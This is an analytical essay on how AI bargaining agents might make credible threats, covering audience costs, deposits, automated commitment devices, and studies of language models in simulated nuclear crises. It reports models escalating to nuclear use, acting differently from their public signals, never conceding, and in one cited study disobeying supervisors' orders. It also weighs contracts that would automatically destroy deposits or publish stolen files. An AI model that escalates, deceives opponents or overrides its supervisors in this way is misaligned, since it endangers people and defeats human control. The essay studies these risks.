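The Airlock is well suited to enforcing a refusal. If two AIs each demand 60% of a resource, one AI's owner could give the Airlock sole power to sign a deal and add a term forbidding any deal worth less than 60%. No valid proof would exist for accepting 40%, so the agent could not give in even if it would otherwise accept. The other side could read this one term far more easily than a neural network. Schelling's house buyer could let the Airlock hold his money and release no more than $16,000, so the seller would have no third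 party to pay off.

A threat to do harm is harder to enforce, because the proofs limit what an agent may do and cannot make it act. The exception is a deadline, when the Airlock itself starts the closing procedure set out in the contract. In the travel contract this is a refund, but the Airlock could also start one that destroys a deposit or publishes a stolen file. The guarantee covers only the start of the procedure, so the threat might still fail if it depended on an outside service. The target would not have to sign anything, since an owner can use a contract to bind its own agent, and the target could not stop the procedure by refusing to check the Airlock.

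The Airlock can therefore hold an agent to "I will not attack" and to "I will not concede" in much the same way. The published theory covers only one agent under one contract, not two agents that bind themselves to incompatible demands. If both used the Airlock to insist on 60%, neither could sign a deal until one of the contracts ended. With a 30-day limit, the deadlock would last at most 30 days. But the limit is optional, and an owner who wanted the strongest possible threat would have a reason to leave it out.

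## Audiences: who punishes an AI agent for backing down

Governments in nuclear crises could not show each other source code, so they needed another way to make their threats credible. Political scientists proposed that a leader could do this by threatening in public, because backing down would then bring punishment at home, known as an audience cost. AI agents have no voters, but how much this matters depends on whether voters made much difference to governments and on who else might punish an agent for backing down.

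### How a penalty makes a threat believable

Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, built the best-known model of the idea. In a simple version, a leader has publicly threatened to fight for a prize, and the opponent has called the threat. The prize is worth *V*, the leader would win it with probability *p*, and fighting costs *c*, so fighting is worth *pV* − *c* on average. Backing down means giving up the prize and paying an audience cost *a*, so it is worth −*a*. The leader fights when

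*pV* − *c* > −*a*

Suppose *V* is 10, *p* is 0.5 and *c* is 8, so fighting is worth −3. With no audience cost, backing down is worth 0, and the leader backs down. With an audience cost of 4, backing down is worth −4, and the leader fights. An opponent who can work this out will believe the threat only if the audience cost is above 3.

The same penalty can push both sides into war. If two leaders with these stakes have each made a threat and would lose 4 by abandoning it, each prefers war at −3 to retreat at −4. They fight, although an even split would have given each of them 5 before they made the threats.

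In Fearon's model, audience costs grow as a public confrontation continues. If they grew by 1 a day in this example, both leaders could still retreat on the second day, but neither would on the fourth. When it becomes clear that only one side has reached the point where it won't retreat, the other gives way. War can follow if both reach that point before either finds out that the other has. The side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down, and the known military balance has no direct effect once the crisis has begun.

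*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes between tying hands and sinking costs. A leader ties hands by creating a penalty that applies only if they back down, and sinks costs by spending something in advance, for example on mobilising troops. Suppose fighting is worth −3 to a leader and backing down is worth 0. Spending 4 on mobilisation without improving the chance of winning lowers these values to −7 and −4, so the leader still backs down. The spending can persuade an opponent only as evidence of how much the leader values the prize, since a leader who cared little about it would probably not have spent the money.

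Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Leaders in his model never bluff with either method. He acknowledged that real leaders sometimes bluff, and that the model does not explain why.

### Whether audiences mattered in real crises

Survey experiments have generally found audience costs. In 2007 the political scientist Michael Tomz gave respondents imaginary crises and found that they disapproved of leaders who made a threat and then backed down. Some explained that the leader had been inconsistent or incompetent, or had damaged the country's credibility. The penalty remained after Tomz accounted for respondents' own policy views.

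Such experiments usually compare a leader who backs down with one who stays out of the crisis. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger objected in 2016 that this changes two things at once, which the course notes *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)* call a "double-barreled" treatment. The leader who backs down has both threatened force, which some respondents dislike in itself, and broken a promise. A penalty for making the threat gives a leader no reason to carry it out. The Duck of Minerva blog post *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* adds that survey respondents dislike inconsistent politicians in general, so their answers may reveal little about concern for the country's reputation.

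Historical studies have found much less evidence of audience costs. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, searched crises since 1945 and found hardly any sign that they shaped events. Leaders seldom made threats clear enough to trap themselves. Voters cared more about whether a policy was sensible than whether the leader had kept a promise. In 1994 President Bill Clinton threatened to invade Haiti when only 31% of Americans supported intervention. Voters were more likely to punish him for carrying out the threat than for dropping it, yet Haiti's leaders gave in.

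The Cuban Missile Crisis looks more favourable to audience-cost theory, but Snyder and Borghard conclude that the audience cost was a secondary worry, which arose only because the public already wanted a hard line. Before they knew about the missiles, 70% of Americans had wanted tougher action against Cuba. Pressure from hawks pushed John Kennedy to warn on 4 September 1962 that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles there. He later told his advisers that doing nothing after such a warning would increase the risks, and his brother said that he would have been impeached if he had not acted. Snyder and Borghard also found that Khrushchev seemed unaware of the audience-cost mechanism. As part of the settlement, Kennedy promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, but he kept that promise secret from the public.

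The historian Marc Trachtenberg also found little support for the theory in a 2012 study of great-power crises that ended without war. The course notes quote his argument that audience costs can work only if the adversary understands that the leader would find it hard to give way.

Defenders of the theory reply that leaders who face heavy audience costs avoid making empty threats, so historians will seldom see a leader punished for backing down. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018), tried to get around this by estimating the costs indirectly. They fitted a model of repeated disputes to monthly records from 1993 to 2007, then calculated what would happen if the costs rose. In about four-fifths of cases, raising one country's costs made it stand firm more often and start more disputes. But raising both countries' costs equally led to more peace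 in 80% of pairs, because each became warier of challenging an opponent that would not retreat.

These estimates cover anything that penalizes backing down, including the concern for national honour that Snyder and Borghard treat separately, so they are compatible with the historical finding that a broken threat adds little to the penalty for looking weak. If that finding is right, public threats constrained governments less than the theory implies, and having no voters is less of a disadvantage for AI agents.

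### Tying hands with a machine

A leader who cannot rely on an audience to punish backing down might use automation instead. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a person still decides whether to launch after a leader makes a public threat, or even delegates the decision to military officers. They argue that automation could tie a leader's hands even if nobody at home would punish a retreat.

Schwartz and Horowitz's precedent is the Soviet system known as Dead Hand, or Perimeter. Once switched on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked its communications link to the country's leaders. If the link was dead, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. This is only a partial precedent for a threat with no way out, because the official still had to make the final decision.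 Dead Hand was also meant to retaliate after an attack, whereas the threat that Schwartz and Horowitz tested was meant to protect a conquest.

Because there is no historical record of governments using automated launch systems for coercion, Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments, publishing their hypotheses in advance. The respondents were two samples of the British public and a group of Members of Parliament (MPs). They read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the first version, Vladimir Putin publicly warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, but does not mention nuclear weapons.

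Respondents then read a version in which Putin explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO did so. In one form of the threat, people kept control of the launch, and in the other, an AI system would launch automatically when Russia's sensors detected a NATO attack. Members of the public read one form, and MPs read both in random order. The first public sample also read that either Putin or a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this wording from the later studies to make the test harder, since a real system might have an override.

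When the threat was explicit, the share of the first sample who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied it rose from 35% to 56%, and support for defying it fell from 54% to 45%. Automation had a less consistent effect. The table compares automated threats with explicit threats under human control.

| | First public sample (800 people, September 2023) | Second public sample (about 1,060 people, February 2024) | MPs (117, October 2024) |
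|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO defies the threat** | About 12 points higher | Significantly higher | 0.6 points higher, not significant |
| **Willingness to defy the threat** | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defiance, against 10.9% | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
| **Expected chance of accidental nuclear use** | Over 13 points higher | Significantly higher | 1.6 points higher, not significant |

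Putin made his threat in public in every version, so he always faced a potential audience cost. The differences in the table therefore suggest that automation can add to the effect of a public threat. But the benefit for the threatener was smaller and less certain among MPs, whose views affect policy more directly.

MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat, even though they thought it hardly more likely to lead to a launch. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, partly because nobody can reason with a computer as they might with a person. MPs may also have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would make it easier to justify backing down to voters. This second explanation depends on the threatened side having an audience. An AI agent that received such a threat would have no voters to persuade, so the result may not carry over.

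The experiment also made verification easy. Respondents learned that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order and, in the automated version, that the system was on. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that doubt on these points could weaken a threat. Similar doubt could weaken an AI agent's threat if its owner might have an override.

### Who might punish an AI agent

The penalty for backing down could be anything that sets back an AI agent's goal, such as lost business for its owner. Snyder and Borghard's criticisms suggest that this penalty requires a person or agent who notices the retreat and minds the broken threat itself, not just the outcome. They also suggest that the opponent must know this person or agent can impose a penalty.

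The operator is the most obvious party to punish an AI agent for backing down, but will probably be lenient. If a purchasing agent threatens to leave a supplier, then learns that nobody else has the parts in stock and signs the contract, its operator will probably be relieved. Voters can be similarly forgiving. Snyder and Borghard describe survey experiments by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz in which audience costs were much smaller when a president could point to new information that justified backing down.

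Customers may be stricter if they are paying for an agent that won't back down. A company might sell agents that promise never to pay a ransom, so that criminals have no reason to attack its clients. If one agent pays, the other clients become more attractive targets and may leave. The company would therefore have a reason to hold its agents to the promise even in cases where paying would be better.

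Customers cannot punish a retreat they never hear about, but they could learn of it from a public log. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco found that a free press can strongly increase audience costs for governments, and a log of agents' threats and their outcomes might have a similar effect. The log would also preserve the exact wording of each threat. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager (2011) found that presidents are punished less for abandoning a vague threat than a specific one. An agent that had to record precise terms would have fewer ways to explain away a retreat. But if the log also recorded what the agent had learned before it backed down, the audience might excuse the retreat.

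Other agents could also form an audience that punishes backing down. Even if they do not disapprove of inconsistency, they may demand more next time from a rival they have seen back down. Some language models in simulated crises cite the rivals watching them as a reason to escalate, so this kind of audience may affect AI agents even if nobody designs it.

An AI agent may also share its reputation with thousands of copies of the same model. If the copies behave alike, opponents can learn about all of them from one copy's retreat. Suppose 1,000 owners use the same model, and a visible retreat by one copy lowers the value of each owner's future deals by 0.01. The total loss is 10, well above the 3 needed to make the threat in the *V* = 10 example believable. But the owner whose agent backed down loses only 0.01, and so has almost no reason to make the agent stand firm.

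The model's developer has more at stake, because all 1,000 owners are its customers. It might train the model to protect the reputation its copies share, which would make each copy's threats more believable. A copy in a minor dispute might then refuse to back down because of the effect on the other 999 owners, even if its own owner wanted to settle.

### Paying a deposit instead

An owner without a suitable audience could create a penalty with a deposit. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) describes "reducible costs", which a party pays in advance and can recover by carrying out its threat. An AI agent could make such a payment through a machine-enforced contract. Suppose it deposits 4 and gets the money back only if it fights. If an opponent calls the threat, the agent loses the deposit by backing down and recovers it by fighting, so it faces the same choice as a leader with an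 audience cost of 4.

A leader who ties hands suffers no penalty if the opponent gives way. The appendix to *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* explains that a reducible cost, by contrast, is not recovered in that case, because the sender never carries out the threat. A contract could return the deposit when the opponent complies, but it would need a reliable way to verify compliance.

Quek tested whether costs make threats more believable by having American adults read about a country that threatened war over some territory. The cost of making the threat was 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Tied hands and sunk costs made the threat more believable only when the cost was high, whereas reducible costs helped even when it was low. Other AI agents might respond differently, but they could check the size of a deposit more easily than estimate how angry an agent's customers would be if it backed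 down.

### How an agent could escape its reputation

An agent with a bad record might start again under a new name, so the penalty for backing down cannot exceed the cost of a new identity. If backing down would lose the agent 4 in business but a new identity costs 1, the agent will take the new identity, and an opponent who knows this will not believe a threat that needs a penalty above 1. Newcomers may have to accept worse terms until they build a record, which makes starting again more expensive. A registry that ties each agent to an identifiable owner would raise the cost further, though an owner could still set up a new company.

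Retraining an AI agent weakens its reputation even if its name stays the same, because the old version's conduct may be a poor guide to how the new one will act. A developer could release a new version and say that the old version's threats no longer apply, much as a new government may abandon its predecessor's policy. Like restoring a backup, this makes it easier to get out of a harmful commitment, but it also makes any commitment less credible.

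Private channels let agents back down without an audience learning of it, as Kennedy did when he secretly agreed to remove US missiles from Turkey. Two agents could settle in an encrypted exchange and publish only the parts of the agreement that make both look firm. A log of every channel would prevent this but also remove a useful way of ending disputes.

### Weaker threats and easier retreats

An agent that faces no penalty for backing down is easier to challenge. In the *V* = 10 example, its opponent knows that the agent will prefer 0 to −3 and can safely ignore the threat. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's results suggest that weaker penalties on both sides could lead to more disputes, since each side would have less reason to fear a challenge. But the agents could also leave those disputes more easily, including when a threat turned out to be a mistake.

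This advantage disappears if agents replace the missing audience with a device that leaves them no choice. An audience cost penalizes retreat, but a leader can still choose to retreat. If the losses from war turn out to be 12 instead of 8, fighting is worth −7, and a leader with an audience cost of 4 will back down. An automatic system with no override would fight in either case.

With a deposit of 4, the agent would still have a choice, as a leader does. It would fight when fighting was worth −3, but back down and lose the deposit when fighting was worth −7. Its opponent could make the same calculation, however, and might try to make fighting worse for the agent until it preferred to retreat. An owner who wanted the threat to remain credible under that pressure would have to risk a larger deposit or use the automatic system.

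## Fear and the reluctance to use nuclear weapons

An audience cost is the political penalty a leader faces for backing down. Brinkmanship relies instead on the danger of holding out, so it works only on an opponent who fears the disaster that could follow. Leaders on both sides were afraid during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and some scholars credit that fear for the peaceful ending. Others give more credit to luck, or to a moral prohibition on using nuclear weapons that developed after 1945. An AI agent might not feel that fear or share that moral objection.

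### How much dread a threat needs

Suppose government B is in a game of Chicken and its opponent has created a chance *q* of war. B gets +1 if it holds out and no war happens, −1 if it concedes, and −*L* if there is a war. Holding out is worth (1 − *q*) − *qL* on average, so B does better by conceding when

*q* > 2 / (*L* + 1)

| How bad war is for B (*L*) | Chance of war needed to make B concede |
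|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 1 | No chance is high enough |

In the last row, war is no worse for B than conceding, so B has no reason to give way no matter how much its opponent raises the risk of war.

This calculation does not require B to feel anything. An AI agent that ranked disaster a thousand times worse than losing a dispute would concede at a 0.2% risk, just as a terrified leader might. Fear can make a person panic, which a preference will not do, but it may also make them stop and look for dangers that nobody has calculated. An agent with only a preference responds to the risks it has estimated, so it will hold out if it puts the chance of war at 0.1% when the true figure is 1%.

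An AI agent might lack people's reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment suggested to New Scientist that the problem may go beyond a lack of emotion, because AI models may not understand "stakes" as people do (quoted in Slashdot, *AIs Can't Stop Recommending Nuclear Strikes In War Game Simulations*, 2026).

An owner may even prefer an agent that doesn't dread disaster. Suppose the opponent can create a 5% risk of war. An owner for whom war is worth −100 would concede, but an agent that acts as though war were worth only −10 would not. If the opponent knows this, it may not create the risk. The owner gains by sending the fearless agent, as long as the opponent doesn't do the same. If both owners send such an agent, neither agent yields to a 5% risk, and both owners face a danger that either would have conceded to avoid.

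### Fear and luck in 1962

In *The Shattered Crystal Ball* (1990), a study of the Cuban Missile Crisis, the psychologist James Blight argued that the leaders could not see where their actions would lead, and that the fear of losing control taught them to be careful. His argument challenges the idea that nuclear weapons act as a crystal ball. Some theorists of war have argued that leaders who could foresee the results of their wars would never have started them, and nuclear weapons seem to provide that foresight because everyone knows how a nuclear war would end.

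Two people close to the events supported this account in endorsements of Blight's book. Robert McNamara, John Kennedy's defence secretary, wrote that he remembered the fear well. Khrushchev's son Sergei thought the account was also true of the Soviet leaders. Their memories are good evidence that people were afraid, but weaker evidence that fear kept the peace.

Other historians emphasise luck. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, a review of the scholarship, finds that recent overviews tend to treat the crisis as both "a lucky draw and a near-catastrophe", and gives books by Martin Sherwin and Serhii Plokhy as examples. In *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, Barton Bernstein writes that the crisis could too easily have become an all-out nuclear exchange. At the time, the United States had about 27,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 3,000.

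Both explanations can be true. John Kennedy may have waited out of fear after the spy plane was shot down, but he could not allow for a specific danger he knew nothing about, such as the tactical nuclear weapons already in Cuba. An AI agent with a strong preference against disaster would likewise be exposed to any danger it had failed to discover.

### The nuclear taboo

Fear of retaliation cannot explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons against opponents that had none. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald examines four occasions when American leaders considered using them: against Japan in 1945, in the Korean and Vietnam wars, and in the 1991 Gulf War. They used them only against Japan. She argues that a taboo developed after 1945, which she described to SGI Quarterly as "a normative prohibition on the use of nuclear weapons". In *Stigmatizing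 the Bomb*, she writes that the taboo has made even the use of small battlefield weapons "practically unthinkable", and she partly credits a worldwide grassroots movement against nuclear weapons.

A taboo differs from fear because it can hold even when using the weapon would be safe and effective. Tannenwald also describes a rival explanation, in which governments follow a convention of non-use because it is obviously rational. On this account, nuclear weapons are uniquely destructive and nobody can defend against them, so everyone gains from an understanding that they stay unused. AI agents might work out a similar convention for themselves if this explanation is right, but would have to acquire the prohibition from people if Tannenwald is right.

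The taboo may be weaker than the long record of non-use suggests. *Atomic Aversion*, a survey experiment, found that Americans had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons and judged a strike mainly by its military usefulness. In *Does the Nuclear Taboo Constrain India and Pakistan?*, Tannenwald (2021) herself found the taboo weak in Pakistan and at risk in India.

AI agents in a commercial dispute might be able to ruin each other without nuclear weapons, for example by destroying data. Prohibiting this would make some of their threats less believable. It would also limit the damage if two agents committed themselves to incompatible demands.

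### Payne's simulated crises

Payne had argued that nobody could say when a machine without fear would back down. In February 2026 Payne published a direct test of this, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. All three companies have since released newer models.

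The models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war, meaning an all-out attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

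The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and the wider the gap between the two sides' actions, the more it gained. A lead of five points won the game immediately. Otherwise, the side ahead at the end won.

Payne also included accidents. Whenever a side took a nuclear-level action, the lowest of which was announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, the simulation had a 5 to 15% chance of replacing it with an action up to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident learned that the change was accidental. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games.

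| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use** | 64% | 86% | 79% |
| **Games in which it reached strategic nuclear threats** | 36% | 64% | 29% |
| **Games in which it reached strategic nuclear war** | 14% | 0% | 7% |
| **Turns on which its action matched its signal** | 75% | 72% | 50% |
| **Wins against other models, no deadline** | 0 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 |
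| **Wins against other models, with a deadline** | 6 of 8 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 |

At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time. But when it moved to the middle of the scale, where nuclear threats begin, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time.

None of the models chose any of the eight conciliatory options, which ranged from a symbolic concession to surrender. The mildest action any of them took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did about 7% of the time. They sometimes reduced the level of violence, but without giving anything up.

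The models did have a limit, though a higher one than Tannenwald's taboo. They treated battlefield nuclear weapons as usable and all-out nuclear war as close to forbidden. GPT-5.2 also tried to confine its strikes to military targets. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) reports that the models showed little horror at the prospect of all-out war, although Payne had reminded them how devastating it would be.

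### What the 95% and 25% figures measure

News reports focused on the figure of 95%. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* reported that nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games, while the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gave the same figure for nuclear threats. Both claims come from the paper, in which Payne reports that both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games and that at least one side reached tactical nuclear use in 95%.

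The two claims are compatible, since 95% of 21 games is 20 games in each case. The one game without tactical use was GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond signalling. But Payne counted a side as having reached tactical use if it took any action at or above that step, and two of the higher steps were only threats to attack cities. The share of games in which a side used a nuclear weapon may therefore be a little lower than 95%.

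Another widely reported figure is that opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time. In the paper, this rate covers all 268 nuclear-level actions that had a following turn, including mere signals. After actions at or above the level of tactical use, the rate is 18% in the main text and 14% (4 of 28) in an appendix. Payne's own article and Axios both present the 25% as the rate after actual nuclear use.

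Conditional threats ("if you do X, I will do Y") did little better. Payne counted 285 of them, and opponents de-escalated after 27%. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and often didn't follow through, so its opponents learned to discount them.

These figures suggest that the models were hard to deter, but they understate how often escalation worked. The count leaves out strikes that won the game immediately, because no turn followed them, so it omits some of the most successful uses of nuclear weapons.

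### GPT-5.2 under a deadline

GPT-5.2 changed the most between scenarios. In games without a deadline, it typically went no further than deploying tactical nuclear weapons forward, and it used them in only 17% of games. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and typically escalated as far as threatening to destroy cities. In one game, whoever held more territory after 15 turns would win a whole mining concession. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", and won the game by using a nuclear weapon.

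GPT-5.2's earlier restraint made its change in behavior more effective. In another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 had usually done less than it threatened and predicted a conventional attack. Immediately afterward, GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear attack.

The deadline may not have caused all of this, because the scenarios also differed in what was at stake. The games without a deadline were about testing alliances or the rise of a new power, while those with one were about a winner-takes-all contest, an expected nuclear attack, the survival of the government or a military standoff. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of stakes and deadline. He mentions earlier rounds in which GPT-5.2 held back in the expected-attack scenario when the deadline was not enforced, which suggests that the deadline had some effect of its own, but he gives no figures for those rounds.

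So a bargaining AI agent's good record in open-ended talks is weak evidence of what it will do just before a contract expires. An opponent can also try to exploit this effect by imposing a deadline, as Schelling advised for compelling rather than deterring, but the agent may attack instead of conceding.

### Whether the games tested fear

Payne suggests that the models may have used nuclear weapons so readily because they lack human fear. The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation. No one could die, and each game had a winner. A side could launch an all-out nuclear attack without destroying itself, because mutual destruction required both sides to choose strategic nuclear war on the same turn, and no game ended that way.

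In the brinkmanship formula, *L* was low. A player who is losing on the last turn of a winner-takes-all game has nothing more to lose. War is then no worse than conceding, as in the bottom row of the table, so no level of risk gives the player a reason to stop. A person playing for points might make the same choice as GPT-5.2, even if they would be frightened in a real crisis.

The accidents came closest to Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance", but they created little shared danger. An accident could take a side to strategic nuclear war only from one of the three steps just below it. Each side's chance of an accident never exceeded 15%, so the chance that accidents alone would take both sides there on the same turn was at most about 2%. Accidents still caused two of the three cases of strategic nuclear war. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one and several tactical strikes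 in the other, and the simulation raised both to strategic nuclear war. In the third case, Gemini chose strategic nuclear war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which it was told that the side that struck first would probably survive.

Other scenarios also pushed the models towards escalation. In one, they were told that backing down would make allies defect. In another, they were told that the nuclear taboo existed for good reason, but that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was the nation's destruction. Conceding also lost ground under the scoring rules, which alone may explain why none of the models did it.

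Payne's best reply is that the models behaved very differently under the same instructions, so the instructions cannot explain everything. In the alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going past nuclear signalling. But these differences don't show how any of the models would act if disaster really were the worst outcome.

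Payne argues that when both sides find each other's threats credible, escalation can speed up instead of slowing down. This conclusion has little support, because his evidence is the three games in which a model played itself.

| | How credible the sides found each other | First nuclear-level action | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude against itself** | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| **GPT-5.2 against itself** | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
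| **Gemini against itself** | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

The two high-credibility pairs had opposite results, and the low-credibility pair reached the nuclear level first. Each pair also played a different scenario. The games show that high credibility doesn't guarantee restraint, but they cannot show that it speeds up conflict.

### Comparisons with human players

People playing war games are the useful comparison, since they don't face real death either. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive and could not represent meaningful differences between opponents, but the study's own wording was more cautious. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which asks whether prompts in Japanese make models more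 restrained, quotes the study's finding that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and change significantly with the scenario. The models Lamparth and colleagues tested are now several generations old.

People have also escalated to nuclear war in games, including Proud Prophet, a 1983 American war game that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) reports that the game shocked its players and helped turn US policy away from the idea that nuclear escalation is controllable. The players' shock resembles the learning through fear that Blight described, and it lasted beyond the game. A language model normally carries nothing from one game into the next unless someone saves a record or trains it on the result.

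Leo Keay, in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, found more agreement between models and people. In hundreds of simulated runs of future wars involving the United States and China, nuclear weapons tended to be used when one side was about to lose a regional war, well before its national survival was at risk. Their use was usually limited, and most conflicts ended in stalemate or bargaining. His exercises with human players had similar results. But Keay had given the model lessons from earlier war games, and those lessons may explain some of the agreement.

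### Later tests with other models and rules

Models have also escalated in studies other than Payne's. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had already found that all five models they tested escalated unpredictably, though the models rarely used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 later models in which better reasoning did not reduce the danger, and some models disobeyed their supervisors' orders by launching nuclear strikes.

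No one appears to have repeated Payne's tournament with the newest models. The closest later test, by League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, gave a different result. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they had AI players act out a border dispute between two nuclear powers called Red and Blue.

| What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|
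| Nothing: the players set their own aims | Nuclear demonstrations, but no war |
| Red received new tactical nuclear weapons | The players found ways out, without demonstrations |
| Red received an instruction to settle the dispute on its own terms | The players used nuclear weapons |

League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the objective the players receive rather than from the models themselves. If so, an owner may remove more restraint by telling a bargaining agent to get its way than by giving it a more powerful weapon.

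They ran each version only a few times and do not claim to have settled the question. Their players also described their moves freely, whereas Payne's chose from a list, and either difference could explain the result. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the objective and the type of move separately.

Free description of moves has its own difficulty, because somebody has to decide what each move leads to. Glenn Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that when a language model decides, its judgements can themselves drive the escalation. Payne's fixed scoring avoided that danger but rewarded the more aggressive side.

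In a small informal test from November 2026, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked current models whether to destroy a missile battery, which would save 1,000 of their own civilians but kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never attacked in 32 trials when the enemy civilians were American, but attacked in 26 of 32 when they were Russian. Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. One blogger's test with a few dozen trials proves little, but it is a reason not to assume that a model reluctant to do harm in one dispute will be reluctant in another, or that a related model will share its reluctance.

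### Human reasoning without human fear

Payne's models lacked whatever fear John Kennedy and Khrushchev felt, but they still reasoned like people about resolve and reputation. In a game against itself, Claude identified a dangerous spiral on both sides and escalated anyway, because otherwise "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". Kennedy felt similarly trapped by his public warning. On 16 October 1962 he told his advisers, "Last month I should have said we don't care" (quoted in Bernstein).

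Kennedy's rivals were real, but Claude was told that regional and global powers were watching when no one was. An owner could therefore create something like an audience cost by adding a sentence to an agent's instructions. Other agents would have reason to believe in it only if they could see that sentence and confirm that the owner wouldn't delete it.

The models also made the fundamental attribution error, the human habit of explaining what others do by their character rather than their circumstances. When an opponent escalated by accident, they treated it as evidence of hostile character. No model told its opponent that its own escalation had been an accident, even though the instructions prompted it to consider doing so. Kennedy did better when he checked whether the loss of the spy plane was an accident. AI agents with readable records might be able to show each other that an action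 was a mistake, but only if they chose to open the records and the other side thought to ask.

The models may have learned this way of thinking from what people have written. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that the best-known books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and that far less has been written about how to de-escalate or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express most of their doubts in private. A model trained on the public record would learn the threats more thoroughly than the hesitation behind them.

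## Dispositions that come from training, not decision

None of the models in Payne's simulated crises ever conceded, but nobody had decided that they shouldn't. John Kennedy, by contrast, chose to issue his warning in September 1962, and a month later he knew which words he regretted. A language model's firmness or softness comes from training, which makes some kinds of answer more likely than others and may have had nothing to do with bargaining. Kokotajlo was optimistic partly because he expected this kind of history to keep most real agents from being pure consequentialists, but training can also produce an agent that holds out when it should settle.

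### When a disposition works as a commitment

A disposition can serve as a commitment if it meets three conditions. It must be stable, so that the agent acts the same way whenever the same kind of situation arises. Others must be able to know about it, because it can't influence an opponent who hasn't noticed it. And it must be hard to change during the dispute, or the opponent can wait for the owner to change it. The American troops in Europe met all three conditions because they stayed where they were, Soviet leaders could see them, and Washington could hardly have withdrawn them in the middle of an attack.

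An agent is in the worst position if it is firm and hard to change but nobody can detect its firmness. It wins no concessions, and it still ends up in conflict with any other firm agent it meets.

An agent that behaves inconsistently can make effective threats more easily than reliable promises. In the game of Chicken, a player should yield once the chance that the other side will stand firm is above one in ten, or one in a thousand if a clash means losing 1,000 instead of 10. An agent that stands firm only occasionally can therefore still win, and since nobody controls when it will do so, it resembles Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance. But if the same agent promises to yield, its opponent can safely rely on the promise only if the chance that the agent will break it is below the same threshold.

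### How steadily models answer

The largest test of stability so far is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, and the AI company Scale AI. It used 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the country that the model was advising and added sentences that raised the pressure, which gave 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers.

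In the escalation scenarios, models could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM. Nearly all of these answers recommended only a threat, and no model recommended using nuclear weapons in 2% or more of its answers.

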